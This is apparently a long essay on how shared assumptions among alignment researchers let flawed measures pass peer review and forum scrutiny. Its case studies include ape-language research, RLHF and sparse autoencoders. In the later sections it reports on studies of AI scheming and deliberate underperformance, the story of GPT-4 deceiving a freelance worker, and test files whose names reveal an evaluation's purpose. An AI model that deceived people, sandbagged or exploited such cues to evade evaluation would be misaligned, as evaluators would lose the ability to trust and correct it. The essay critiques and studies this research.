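These disputes show that alignment researchers don't share a single framing for everything. But researchers can disagree about whether AI will take over, when it will arrive and which research deserves money, and still agree without discussion on what to label "deceptive". The surveys cover the large questions because people know they disagree on those. A framing that everyone shares is unlikely to become a survey question unless an outsider writes the survey.

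### Selecting people for shared values

Some effective altruists have warned their movement against choosing people for being "value-aligned", meaning that they share the movement's values and outlook. The practice appeals to people who want to do the most good with each dollar, because agreeing with colleagues saves time.

According to the warning, a group chosen in this way suffers later because its members tend to share assumptions. The most dangerous are those that members don't recognise as assumptions, since nobody can question them. The group may welcome criticism of details as a sign of clear thinking, but someone who questions a central belief risks looking as if they have not understood it, particularly when the belief comes from leaders admired for their intelligence. People who don't fit in leave or never apply, so the group becomes more alike and hears fewer objections.

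The evidence for the warning is mostly personal impressions of effective altruism between 2015 and 2020, along with some survey figures. Between 64% and 81% of effective altruists surveyed from 2014 to 2019 favoured consequentialism, the view that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong, compared with 23% of professional philosophers. Selection could explain the difference, since a movement devoted to producing good outcomes will attract people who care about outcomes. Persuasion could also explain it, and consequentialists would add that the view might be correct.

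Some selection for shared views is reasonable, because a group has to take some things for granted. A laboratory that had to defend the scientific method to every new member would get little done. Two researchers may both want above all to prevent an AI takeover and still disagree about whether an AI that lies because it was told to is being deceptive. A team could therefore insist on the shared goal and deliberately look for people who would state the problem differently. But interviewers may mistake a candidate's doubts about the definition of deception for indifference to the goal, and turn the candidate down.

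### Few partners and little time

Alignment researchers formed a closed circle partly because, for years, there were few people outside it to work with. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had considered alignment "very fringe". Saphra compared academics' suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Much of what network researchers would call the field's homophily may have come from who was available to meet, rather than from choice.

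That has begun to change, and Saphra now calls safety a very popular topic among students. But a willing partner may still lack the background. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. The detector team would have to explain a lot to such a person before getting useful comments. Explaining might also help the four, since they would have to say what they mean by deception to someone who doesn't already know.

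Close ties also save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone you already know is much easier, because you have to check a stranger first. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. If Hobbhahn is right, a team that spends half a year looking for the ideal critic may publish its correction after people have stopped using the model it studied.

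This speed helps most with questions that people who share a framing can answer. A friend who has built a similar probe can tell the four within an hour why their training run crashed. If they ask whether their data are sound, the same friend, who shares their framing, may say yes just as quickly. Krueger once collected the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

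## Why do reviewers and online communities pass the same swap?

Journals and conferences send a paper to several reviewers because one may notice what another misses. This helps less when the reviewers tend to miss the same things. Suppose five people review the detector team's paper, and each has a 50% chance of overlooking a problem swap. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five overlook it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

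Now suppose the five reviewers share a framing that hides the swap from all of them in 40% of cases. In the other 60%, each reviewer misses it one time in six, independently of the rest. Each still misses half of all swaps, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. But all five miss it with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)⁵, or just over 40%. Their errors are correlated, meaning they tend to be wrong about the same cases, so adding reviewers helps less than it seems to.

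| Number of reviewers | All miss the swap (independent errors) | All miss the swap (shared framing) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 42% |
| 5 | 3% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% |

If a shared framing hides a share h of swaps from every reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses a share m of the rest, then the share that all n reviewers miss is h + (1 − h)mⁿ. Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term.

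Nobody knows what h is in alignment research, and an editor would have trouble estimating it because each reviewer's own record looks the same in both cases. The panel's record might even look excellent, since five reviewers would catch nearly every swap that the framing doesn't hide, and the hidden ones might never be discovered.

A sixth reviewer with the same framing would make almost no difference, but one without it could help even if they were worse at reviewing. If this person missed 60% of swaps, whether or not the framing hid them from the others, the panel would miss 24% instead of 40%. That assumes the editor listens to the one reviewer who objects.

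The example may be too pessimistic in assuming that no reader can notice a swap the framing obscures. If each reader had a 5% chance of noticing such a swap, five readers would miss about 31% of all swaps, but fifty would miss only 3%. This is a good argument for posting research where many people will read it, provided they read it independently.

### Favour for one's own school of thought

The sociologists Travis and Collins observed grant committees at Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council. In a 1991 article, they argued that cognitive particularism, which is favour for work from one's own school of thought, mattered more than old boys' networks, in which reviewers look after friends and former colleagues. Critics of peer review have long complained about these networks, but Travis and Collins expected them, as usually understood, to have little effect on the overall direction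 of science. The effects might differ because favours to friends can go to many kinds of research, whereas favours to a school of thought all push in the same direction.

*The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) recounts some of what Travis and Collins heard in committees on physics grants. Members thought it crucial to know a referee's camp when reading the referee's report. One said of some reports, "It's a club". When all the referees for one grant came from a single camp, a committee member asked the organisers for more reports, because the referees "belonged to a mutual admiration society".

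The committee could correct for the referees' views in that case because a member knew that the field had camps and who belonged to each. An editor handling the detector team's paper might not know this, and could mistake four referees who build deception detectors at four different organisations for a varied panel, even though all four count instructed lies as deception.

A few remarks from committee meetings can't show how common cognitive particularism is, but people in other funding systems describe similar problems. *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation* reports interviews with 98 people involved in French clinical research grants. Of these, 49 had experienced or suspected conflicts of interest related to scientific discipline, compared with 28 for rivalry or cronyism. External reviewers mentioned disciplinary conflicts more often than applicants did (17 of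 27, compared with 15 of 33), so the complaints didn't come only from disappointed applicants. *Similar-to-me effects in the grant application process* found that panel members at the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a successor to the council that Travis and Collins studied, tended to favour applicants with characteristics like their own, though those applicants didn't necessarily share their ideas.

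Asking reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid doesn't remove the problem. The journal *PLOS ONE* does this, yet Teplitskiy and colleagues found that its reviewers still gave slightly higher scores to authors who were closer to them in the co-authorship network. The researchers think the most likely reason is that people who work together tend to share views on disputed scientific questions.

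None of this requires dishonesty. An honest referee might accept the detector team's labels without checking them, but closely examine the labels in a paper that defined deception differently.

Reviewers can disagree about whether a sample is large enough, whether the writing is clear and whether the paper deserves acceptance, while all of them take the meaning of "deceptive" for granted. Their agreement on overall verdicts is low. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the *PLOS ONE* reviewers reached 0.19, and Teplitskiy and colleagues report that most fields fall between 0.10 and 0.40. These figures don't measure whether reviewers share assumptions, so they don't rule out a shared blind spot.

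### When outsiders defer to the experts

Funders sometimes put people from several disciplines on one panel, so at least some members should lack the applicants' framing. *Beyond blind faith* (Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow, 2006) draws on 81 interviews about twelve such panels in the humanities and social sciences. Panelists said they followed several rules to be fair, including judging a proposal by the standards of its own discipline, deferring to whoever knew the subject, and accepting that different fields use different methods.

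According to Lamont and colleagues, these rules give experts' voices more weight than non-experts'. One panelist, a specialist on China, did not want the panel to get enthusiastic about any proposal until specialists had endorsed it. Every panelist they interviewed believed that their panel had identified the most deserving proposals.

Deferring to experts weakens the protection that a mixed panel seems to offer, even though it usually makes sense, since a historian who overrules an economist on economics will often be wrong. Suppose a philosopher on a grant panel wonders whether a model that lies on request is deceiving anyone. The panel's expert on detectors replies that researchers in the area normally build their data this way. That may be true, and by the panel's own rules the philosopher should probably drop the point. The record will then show that people from two disciplines approved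 the proposal, although only one of them judged the part that mattered.

Lamont and colleagues studied fellowship competitions, not AI research, and relied mostly on what panelists remembered. Panels with more at stake might argue harder.

### How alignment work gets reviewed

Much alignment research reaches its readers before any formal reviewer has seen it. Researchers throughout machine learning post preprints, papers made public before peer review. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it takes place. Some alignment researchers publish mainly, or at least first, on LessWrong, an online forum for people interested in rationality. Transformer describes LessWrong's discussions as detailed, quick and in good faith to a degree rarely seen in traditional venues.

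LessWrong has a more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To become a member, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators do not think working on alignment professionally is enough. This rule presumably keeps out much poor material, but it also lets current members decide what good alignment work looks like. Someone who states the field's problems in unfamiliar terms may find it harder to impress them. Some users have complained that the bar is so high that LessWrong has become the real alignment forum.

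In a 2023 LessWrong post, David Krueger listed several reasons safety researchers don't publish in the usual machine-learning venues: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they are too busy, nobody wants to, and "We don't know how to write ML papers". These reasons are understandable, but writing for strangers would make researchers explain terms that their friends accept without explanation.

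Conference review doesn't guarantee a careful reading, though. Reviewing a dense technical paper is difficult, unpaid and often compulsory, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. The practice became common enough that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, added a statement to its ethics page condemning it. If three reviewers paste the same paper into the same chatbot, their combined reports may reflect little more than one reviewer's judgement.

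AI companies also review papers internally before publication. A former OpenAI employee described "an enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who went through the company's papers and blog posts. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was right. This is one anonymous person's account, but it shows that a paper can pass many readers without getting more scientific scrutiny. In the formula above, n includes only people who are looking for the error.

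### Whether anyone checks independently

Researchers can also catch mistakes after publication by repeating each other's work. In a pilot reported in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of this. Four dealt with training models on human feedback, three with safety tests, two with mechanistic interpretability and one with robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

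With so few papers, the true rate could still be well above zero. When a sample of n papers contains no cases, one standard method puts the upper end of the 95% interval at z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96. For ten papers, this gives 27.8%. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field. That seems plausible, but Navaie coded the papers alone, and a larger study with a second coder was still under way.

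Counting the replications that a paper cites also misses any done after it was published. A fairer test would follow each paper for a few years and see whether anyone tried to replicate it.

Nine of the ten papers had a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risks. Navaie credits the field for this but notes that the standard was low. The result also fits the earlier worry about a team that answers every objection by adding another sentence on limitations.

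Rerunning the detector team's code on the same data would not expose the swap. Another group might expose it by building its own dataset from the definition at the start of the paper, because it would have to decide for itself which examples count as deception and might choose lies that no prompt asked for. If the probe failed on those, both teams would want to know why. This kind of replication is rare because it takes extra work.

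### What early votes do to later readers

An online forum can give a paper far more readers than a journal would ask to review it. But those readers see each other's reactions before forming their own, so their errors may not be independent even where their framings differ.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this in *Social Influence Bias*, an experiment on a news site whose users could vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some of about 100,000 new comments a single up-vote or down-vote and left most alone. The first person to see a comment with the extra up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first person to see an untouched comment. By the end, comments with an extra up-vote had scores 25% higher on average. An extra down-vote had no lasting effect, because later readers tended to correct it.

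The detector team's first readers would probably be friends, who might well upvote the post. LessWrong also gives more weight to votes from users with more karma, so approval from a few established members quickly raises a post's score. In the example of fifty readers, suppose a high score and some admiring comments make each person read less critically, and the chance of noticing an obscured swap falls from 5% to 1%. All fifty would then miss 24% of swaps instead of 3%.

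That is only an illustration. Muchnik and colleagues studied comments about the news, where a vote takes a second and little depends on it. They did not measure whether people overlook errors in work that others have praised. Researchers reading a technical post may pay less attention to its score, or may enjoy finding a mistake in something popular.

In 2022, LessWrong began letting readers vote separately on a comment's overall quality and on whether they agree with it. Readers can therefore upvote a well-argued objection while rejecting its conclusion. If someone comments that the detector team's models lied only because a prompt told them to, the comment could score high on quality and low on agreement, and stay visible. With a single vote, readers who disagreed might have pushed it down the page.

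Some users have proposed going further and giving more weight to comments that appeal to people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on X, already works this way. It predicts how a user will rate a note by adding up four things:

- the general mood of all users
- how generous this user's ratings tend to be
- how helpful the note is
- the user's "polarity" multiplied by the note's polarity, which is positive when they lean the same way and negative when they don't

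A simplified example, which ignores mood and generosity, shows what the last part does. Suppose a camp of 90 users rates one comment 1 and a camp of ten rates it 0, so its average is 0.9. Both camps rate a second comment 0.8. Ranking by average would put the first comment on top. The model assigns the camps polarities of +1 and −1. A helpfulness of 0.5 and a polarity of 0.5 can then account for the first comment's ratings, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The second comment gets a helpfulness of 0.8 and a polarity of 0, so it ranks higher.

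This could help an objection raised by only a few people, if the objection persuades readers on both sides of the forum's usual arguments. But the model identifies the camps from users' votes. If every user counts instructed lies as deception, their votes won't show two camps on that question. Separate votes for agreement have the same limit, because readers can only vote on an objection after somebody has posted it.

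### Could an AI model be the missing outsider?

AI models have no co-authors to offend and no grant that depends on the detector team's first paper. They can also read a draft in minutes. A model that flagged swaps human reviewers miss would be very valuable, even if it were mediocre in other ways.

An AI reviewer might not notice these swaps, because models learn from what people have written, including papers that already call instructed lies deception. Developers also train models on human judgements. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that where those judgements are systematically flawed, this training rewards work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors will mainly be ones that human reviewers miss. They are writing about models that produce research, but a model trained to write reviews that researchers approve of could acquire the same blind spots.

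Asking several different models may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question with equally tempting wrong answers, this would happen by chance a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

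Some of that overlap probably comes from the questions, since an especially tempting wrong answer will also attract people. The benchmark questions also have fixed answers, so they don't test whether a model notices a problem swap, which is a mismatch between a question and the work that claims to answer it. The figure therefore shows that a second model is not a fully independent reviewer, but it doesn't measure how often two models would overlook the same swap.

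Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI models to make different mistakes from people. For example, an AI researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. Such mistakes make AI-written research harder for people to check, but they would be an advantage in a reviewer that also noticed real problems. Nobody seems to have given people and models the same papers with known swaps and compared what each group missed, which would show whether models catch swaps that people don't.

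### How well models judge safety proposals

The closest existing test comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. The model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as why defences that do well on benchmarks fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

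From these scores, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and rated one proposal at least two points above the other. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred. In August 2026, the best model, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and others scored as low as 41%, which is no better than guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were then among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues estimate that other safety researchers would agree with the first researcher's choice 77% of the time.

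These results give little reason to trust the models' opinions of safety proposals. They are less informative about problem swaps, because the correct answer in the test is whatever an experienced researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues recruited all ten researchers from the MATS programme and Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and acknowledge that the researchers' views may not be representative. A model that scored 100% would reproduce this small group's preferences. If the group shared a framing that hid a swap, such a model would prefer the same flawed proposal, and adding it to the calculation with five reviewers would add another reviewer that misses the same 40%.

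The researchers' instructions also matter, because Baig and colleagues asked them not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models were given the same instruction but often didn't follow it. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' stated reasons seemed to be based on that question, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. On 18 pairs that shared a question, hiding it made the models 17 percentage points more accurate.

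Attention to the question biased predictions of what researchers prefer, but it might help a reviewer, because checking for a swap means comparing a piece of work with the question it was supposed to answer. The instruction was sensible, because Opus 4.6 had invented many of the questions by working backwards from existing proposals, and a good idea could drift from an invented question without harm. Eighteen pairs is also a very small sample. Still, a model would score worse on the benchmark for preferring a dull proposal that answers the question over an exciting one that doesn't.

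The human scores show how uncertain such judgements are. The researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues they had not yet talked to only 53% of the time. Overall agreement was no higher after discussion, at 49%. It rose only where researchers said they were strongly confident, from 59% to 68%.

Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to study why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. Uncertainty about how far a proposal answered its question accounted for only 5%. However, studying disagreements cannot reveal an assumption that all ten researchers share, because none of them would have disputed it.

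A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* thought that neither the people nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the published schedule of 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every fifteen proposals. A referee who spends a day with the detector team's paper and data could do much better than these figures suggest.

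### Ten papers with one assumption

A swap in a single paper may do limited harm if other papers approach the question differently. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a company combining many studies to decide whether its next model is safe. In their example, AI agents produce ten papers, each with some evidence that the model is not scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals. The case looks strong if the papers are independent, but it could be very weak if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, even though each paper is reasonable on its own terms.

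Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming before any studies are done. Each study is certain to look reassuring if the model is not scheming, and has a 50% chance of doing so if it is. Ten independent reassuring studies lower the chance of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

If an assumption behind all ten studies is wrong, they will look reassuring whatever the model is doing. With a 10% chance of that, the probability that all ten look reassuring when the model is scheming is 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 0.101. The chance of scheming after ten such papers is then 0.101/(1 + 0.101), or about 9%. Ten more papers with the same assumption would hardly change it, but testing the assumption could reduce it much further.

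Researchers might all assume that detecting instructed lies amounts to detecting deception. Ten teams could then each build a different probe, test it on a different model and report a score above 90%. A safety assessment that listed these results separately would make the evidence look much stronger than it is, because all ten results depend on the same assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to three sources. AI agents may share weights and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and the studies themselves may share methods and concepts. Two papers that use the same technique are easy to recognise as related. Other links are harder to find, and comparing papers in pairs can miss a dependence among a larger group. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, such as diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend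 on which, but somebody has to recognise the assumption that the papers share before drawing such a diagram.

### AI collaborators and problems that come ready-made

AI models also increasingly do the research, and they can be very good at it once someone has defined the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same score.

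Sherburn defines research taste as including the ability to pick interesting problems, but the benchmark deliberately leaves this out by giving each model a fixed problem. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents had reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. As the title suggests, people had already defined these failures and knew how to measure them, so these agents also worked on problems chosen for them and did not have to decide what should count as deception.

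Both results are impressive, but neither tests whether an AI collaborator would notice that a measure no longer matched the problem. An agent that is skilled at experiments but works on a problem fixed in advance could make a swap harder to undo. If the detector team asks an agent to improve on 96%, it might find a probe overnight that reaches 99% on the same labels. The four would then have a stronger result and even less reason to look at the spreadsheet.

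According to Bowkis and colleagues, people mostly choose the measures for now, and AI agents try to improve the scores. They expect agents to start proposing measures as automation advances, and think people will find flaws in these harder to spot. Any flaw would carry over into all the later research that uses the measure. The detector team's label was in one spreadsheet, where a colleague could still read the prompts. A label that an agent invented and thousands of automated experiments relied on would be much harder to trace.

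## What do known cases show about who notices a swap?

Real research gives a better idea than the detector example of who notices a problem swap. In the 1970s, psychologists who wanted to know whether apes could learn language spent years on an easier question, until one of them noticed. Critics see similar mistakes in three areas of alignment research: experiments on scheming, training from human feedback, and attempts to find a model's concepts in its internal activity. Researchers in those areas accept some of the criticism and reject the rest.

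### An enthusiast counts his chimpanzee's signs

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) recounts attempts to teach apes sign language. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner took in Washoe, an infant chimpanzee from the American space programme. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", a phrase she seemed to have invented. A gorilla named Koko learned more than 1,000 signs, and in 1978 her trainer, Francine Patterson, announced that language was "no longer the exclusive domain of man". Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, shared the excitement. He named his own chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky and hoped that Nim would one day interpret for him among wild chimpanzees in Africa.

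These researchers wanted to know whether an ape could learn a language, in which a limited number of signs can form endless new sentences. In practice, they mostly studied whether an ape made signs that a hopeful observer could interpret. They recorded the most impressive examples without estimating how many would occur by chance.

Some invented numbers show why that matters. A chimpanzee that knows 132 signs can make 132 × 132 = 17,424 ordered pairs. Suppose 20 of these would seem apt to an observer in any given situation. If the animal paired signs at random, about one pair in every 1,000 would seem apt, and someone who lived with the animal for years would see many more than 1,000 pairs. Washoe's signing was surely not random, and she may have named the water and then the bird. Nobody could choose between these explanations without a record of all the pairs that meant nothing.

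Terrace documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers, then spent long hours going through the videos and counting. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim to make the right signs. Something similar had happened in the early 20th century with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's breathing. Terrace also considered that Nim might have produced sentences because he had learned that frantic signing brought food or tickles sooner. Nim's most famous sentence fits this explanation well. It had 16 signs but only five different ones, and 15 of the 16 were "give", "orange", "me" or "eat".

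Terrace and three co-authors published the results in 1979, ten years after the Gardners' first major paper on Washoe, and funders withdrew from the field. Terrace was an insider, and he found the mistake even though he had hoped for the opposite result. He could find it because he had kept the dull material as well as the impressive examples, and had asked what else might produce the same signs.

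Terrace was not the only insider with doubts. Patterson's collaborators regularly accused her of reading too much into Koko's signing and of picking the best anecdotes for the press. But Summerfield and colleagues attribute the research's downfall to Terrace's numbers. An accusation of bias is easy to dismiss as a difference of opinion, but anyone defending Nim's sentences had to explain the counts.

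### Evidence that AI models scheme

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, tell this story because they see similar habits in research on scheming. They say they want better evidence because they take the risk seriously. They criticize researchers for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing models as if they had human beliefs and desires.

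One of their examples closely resembles the invented detector team's mistake. In a study of whether models hide their abilities, researchers told some models to answer certain questions wrongly and others to answer correctly. The first group gave more wrong answers, and the researchers warned evaluators about models that underperform on purpose. But the result could simply mean that models tend to follow instructions, which would worry evaluators much less.

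Another example is the widely repeated story in which GPT-4 deceived a freelance worker. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and browsed it on the model's behalf.

They also suggest a way to separate a model's behaviour from the story around it. Many experiments give a model two conflicting instructions in a menacing scenario and report how often it follows the wrong one. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a harmless conflict, such as an instruction to recommend one dessert and information that another is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model follows the wrong instruction in 10% of the menacing cases. If it also does so in 10% of the dessert cases, the experiment probably measured how models handle conflicting instructions. If it does so in only 1% of the dessert cases, something about the menacing scenario affects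 its behaviour.

Summerfield and colleagues warn of "groupthink" because a small set of overlapping authors from a tight-knit community wrote most of the papers. Co-authorship figures suggest that safety researchers mostly write with one another, but this falls far short of the full set of symptoms Janis asked investigators to find. Haste could explain missing controls just as well as groupthink. The critics accept that models improve so quickly that a study with every possible control might come out too late to be useful.

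A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers welcomed the criticism and agreed with most of what it said about anecdotes and controls. But the researcher thought the need for controls depends on a study's aim:

- If the aim is to find out how likely a model is to misbehave, controls are essential, because a model will do almost anything if told to.
- If the aim is to find out whether a model is capable of some sophisticated behaviour, a single clear demonstration may be enough, provided that it could not be an accident.
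- If the aim is to find failures in a model that is supposed always to behave well, one failure disproves the claim.

The same researcher rejected the complaint about human-like language, arguing that avoiding words such as "goal" and "pretend" would make papers much harder for the public to understand, with no scientific benefit. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor who can play many parts. The researcher replied that users mostly meet one particular character, so that character's apparent beliefs and goals matter even if the actor has none. Another commenter added that nobody can define strategic deception without saying what the deceiver believes.

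The distinction between aims is a good defence of many individual studies, and their authors often stated their limits. One paper described its result as an existence proof that could not show how often the behaviour would occur in practice. But other people can later cite such a study as evidence of what models usually do. The swap then happens after the experiment, and the original team may have done nothing wrong. A reviewer who read only that team's paper would have nothing to object to.

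The critics were outsiders in that they did not share the framing, but they had ties to the field. Their institute employs alignment researchers, and they thank Geoffrey Irving, one of the field's best-known figures, for comments. They published about two years after the first of the experiments they discuss.

### Training from human feedback, a disputed case

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training rewards the first model for answers that score well. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, intended it as a first step. People cannot reliably judge work they don't understand, so he planned to move on to methods in which AI systems would help them judge, such as a debate between two systems.

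In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that this next step hardly ever came. Teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic built larger language models, applied RLHF to them, and often called this alignment research. Ngo sees little difference between the work in OpenAI's papers on the subject and what someone who only wanted more capable models would have done. One example is WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo recalls hearing it justified as alignment work because a model that can look things up may be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which drew many billions of dollars into AI.

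Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI during this period, blames the wider community for not speaking up, saying that people were afraid to criticise the powerful and too willing to believe that colleagues had good motives. While writing the history, Ngo discovered that they had once strongly downvoted a post that raised the subject, probably for fear of alienating OpenAI. Outsiders can't easily detect a vote like that, and on LessWrong it would have made the post less visible.

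Christiano had already defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers need to try basic solutions before they can study where those fail, and that more ambitious methods have many of the same technical ingredients. He thought others would have developed RLHF anyway, and that ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have made ChatGPT about as successful. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days. He also argued that holding back would lead to faster and more abrupt progress later, once people realised what the models could do.

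Ngo disputes the point about ordinary training. OpenAI reported that its human raters preferred a model trained with RLHF to one more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. This is substantial evidence that RLHF made models more attractive to users, although the difference is probably exaggerated because the RLHF model was trained to please those same raters.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued with Christiano in the comments on that post about how much the launch of ChatGPT had mattered. Habryka compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, which Christiano called unreasonable. Habryka turned out to be counting all spending on AI, including that of the large technology companies, at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Ten billion is only 2% to 5% of that, which Christiano was happy to accept. They had been using "investment" in different senses,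 a small instance of the representational gaps that Cronin and Weingart described. They still disagreed about the launch's effect, because Christiano thought it had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks and Habryka thought eight to sixteen.

The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems whose output people struggle to check, agreed in a reply to Ngo that the arguments about later, more abrupt progress now look weak, but defended RLHF as a first step. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have known whether debate had helped or the human ratings alone had been enough. The team's head also objected that Ngo assumes alignment research did almost no good, even though current models could be doing far more harm than they are. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably estimate what would have happened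 otherwise, and that how far people were rationalising matters more. Motives are also hard to establish, especially years later.

Christiano does not seem to have swapped one problem for another. He had a next step in mind, expected a first prototype around the end of 2018, and warned that progress on RLHF was not automatically progress on alignment. He also admits that he miscalculated badly, since the more advanced methods only started to work in interesting ways with models about 100 times bigger than he had expected. A plan with a next step and an expected date lets other people ask why that step is late. Researchers who later adopted the method without the rest of the plan and called it alignment are more plausible examples of a swap. Both accounts may therefore be partly right, but about different people.

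Habryka, an insider, says he has argued since about 2021 that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. That was about four years after the work began. Two outside journalists, Sebastian Mallaby and Karen Hao, also noticed that safety arguments had helped speed up AI. Ngo thinks both were only partly right. Mallaby, for instance, lists Christiano among those who favoured scaling up OpenAI's early language models, which Christiano denies. Outsiders can evidently see a pattern that insiders are reluctant to discuss, but their mistakes about details make them easier to dismiss.

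### Sparse autoencoders

The clearest recent case comes from interpretability. A language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, x. Many researchers suspect that x is the sum of a few directions from a much larger set, with each direction standing for one concept. They use sparse autoencoders to look for these directions. A sparse autoencoder approximates x as x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction it has learned and each z, usually zero, is how strongly that direction is active. Standard training minimises the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …). The first term is the error in reconstructing x, and the second is a penalty that keeps most of the z's at zero.

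Researchers hoped the learned directions would be the model's own concepts, but they had no list of those concepts to check against. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, most studies relied on proxies such as reconstruction error.

This proxy can mislead. Suppose a model represents two concepts by the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the concepts always occur together and equally strongly in the training data. Every x then lies along the diagonal, so an autoencoder can reconstruct all of the data perfectly with a single direction halfway between the two. The penalty is also lower for one direction than for two. The autoencoder therefore gets a perfect score without finding either concept, and it will fail when one of them occurs alone.

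Sparse autoencoders became popular after researchers found interpretable directions in small language models in 2023. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind once named scaling them up as one of its two main goals. In May 2024 Stephen Casper, a critic of this line of research, complained in *EIS XIII* that Anthropic's latest work on them consisted of illustrative examples and "cherry-picked proofs of concept". Casper wrote that the work was useful science but did not show that the method could compete with others at finding and fixing problems in models.

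The following year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team ran a test of that kind. They wanted a task they could describe "without making any reference to interpretability", so they chose detecting harmful user requests. They included requests disguised with tricks that the detectors had not seen in training. An ordinary probe, like the detector team's, was almost perfect even on these. A detector using one direction from a sparse autoencoder could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 directions could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar requests. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

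The autoencoders did help the team find flaws in its data. The harmful and harmless requests came from different sources and differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a detector based on the brackets could have scored well. The team corrected this before the final comparison. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could identify such flaws about as well. The paper supports the DeepMind results but is not fully independent of them, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

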